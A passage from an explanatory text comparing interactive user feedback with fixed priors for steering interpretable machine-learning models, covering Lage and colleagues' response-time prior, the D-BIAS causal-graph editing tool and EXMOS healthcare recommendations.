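Priors are also easier to test. A developer can train the model with the prior, without it, and with a random mask, then compare the results on new data. Feedback sessions are harder to repeat, because each correction changes the model and can change which items it selects next. Replaying stored corrections would test those corrections, but not how another user would respond.

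Reversing user feedback or a fixed prior usually means retraining the model, unless the system works on word weights, as EluciDebug does, or on constraints, as ReasonX does. Removing a prior takes a single decision, but removing one user's mistake can be more complicated because later corrections may have been made in response to the model that the mistake produced.

Feedback makes it easier to identify the person responsible, provided the system keeps a log, whereas a prior may come from a development team that the hospital's staff have never met. One EXMOS participant suggested that individuals propose changes and that a responsible group of nurses and doctors test them and accept or decline them. Group review can also reduce errors. If three radiologists each identify the irrelevant feature correctly 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be right 78% of the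 time. The benefit is smaller if the same explanation misleads all three.

### Combining the two

Developers can collect feedback once and use it as a prior. Lage and colleagues do this with the time people need to work out what a model will predict. They look for the model M that maximises

p(X | M) · p(M)

The first factor is high for models that fit the data X well. The second, the prior, is higher for models whose output people can predict faster.

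The procedure starts by training hundreds of models and keeping those that are accurate enough. People then try to predict the outputs of one of them. The system uses their response times to estimate the times for similar models and how uncertain each estimate is. It then tests the model whose outputs people could plausibly predict fastest. Suppose the estimate is 30 seconds for one model, give or take 2, and 33 seconds for another, give or take 10. The system tests the second, because that model's time could be as low as 23 seconds.

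In an experiment with machine-learning researchers, response times fell over ten rounds, and practice explained only a small part of the change. The method chose a tree with few nodes and short paths for mushroom data, and a tree that used few features for census data. A developer who fixed one definition of simplicity in advance would probably have chosen a worse tree for one of the two tasks. However, a prior based on response speed, like a sparsity prior, does not protect against shortcuts.

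Users can also edit a prior that a program has drafted. Ghai (2023), in *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach*, describes D-BIAS, a tool that infers a network of causes and effects from a dataset. Users correct arrows that look wrong, then delete or weaken those that represent a social bias, such as an arrow from gender to job. The tool then simulates a new dataset from the edited network. A log shows which arrows the user deleted and which features were affected. Ghai reports that D-BIAS improved fairness, trust and accountability. A mistaken edit would still act like a wrong prior and affect every model trained on the new data.

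For healthcare, *Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2023) recommends offering both manual and automated changes and letting users override the automated ones. The 2025 study calls this hybrid steering but did not test it. Automatic checks could also limit the harm from users' mistakes. The 2023 paper suggests warning users when their settings would remove a large share of the training records, since a model trained on too few patients may do badly on new ones.
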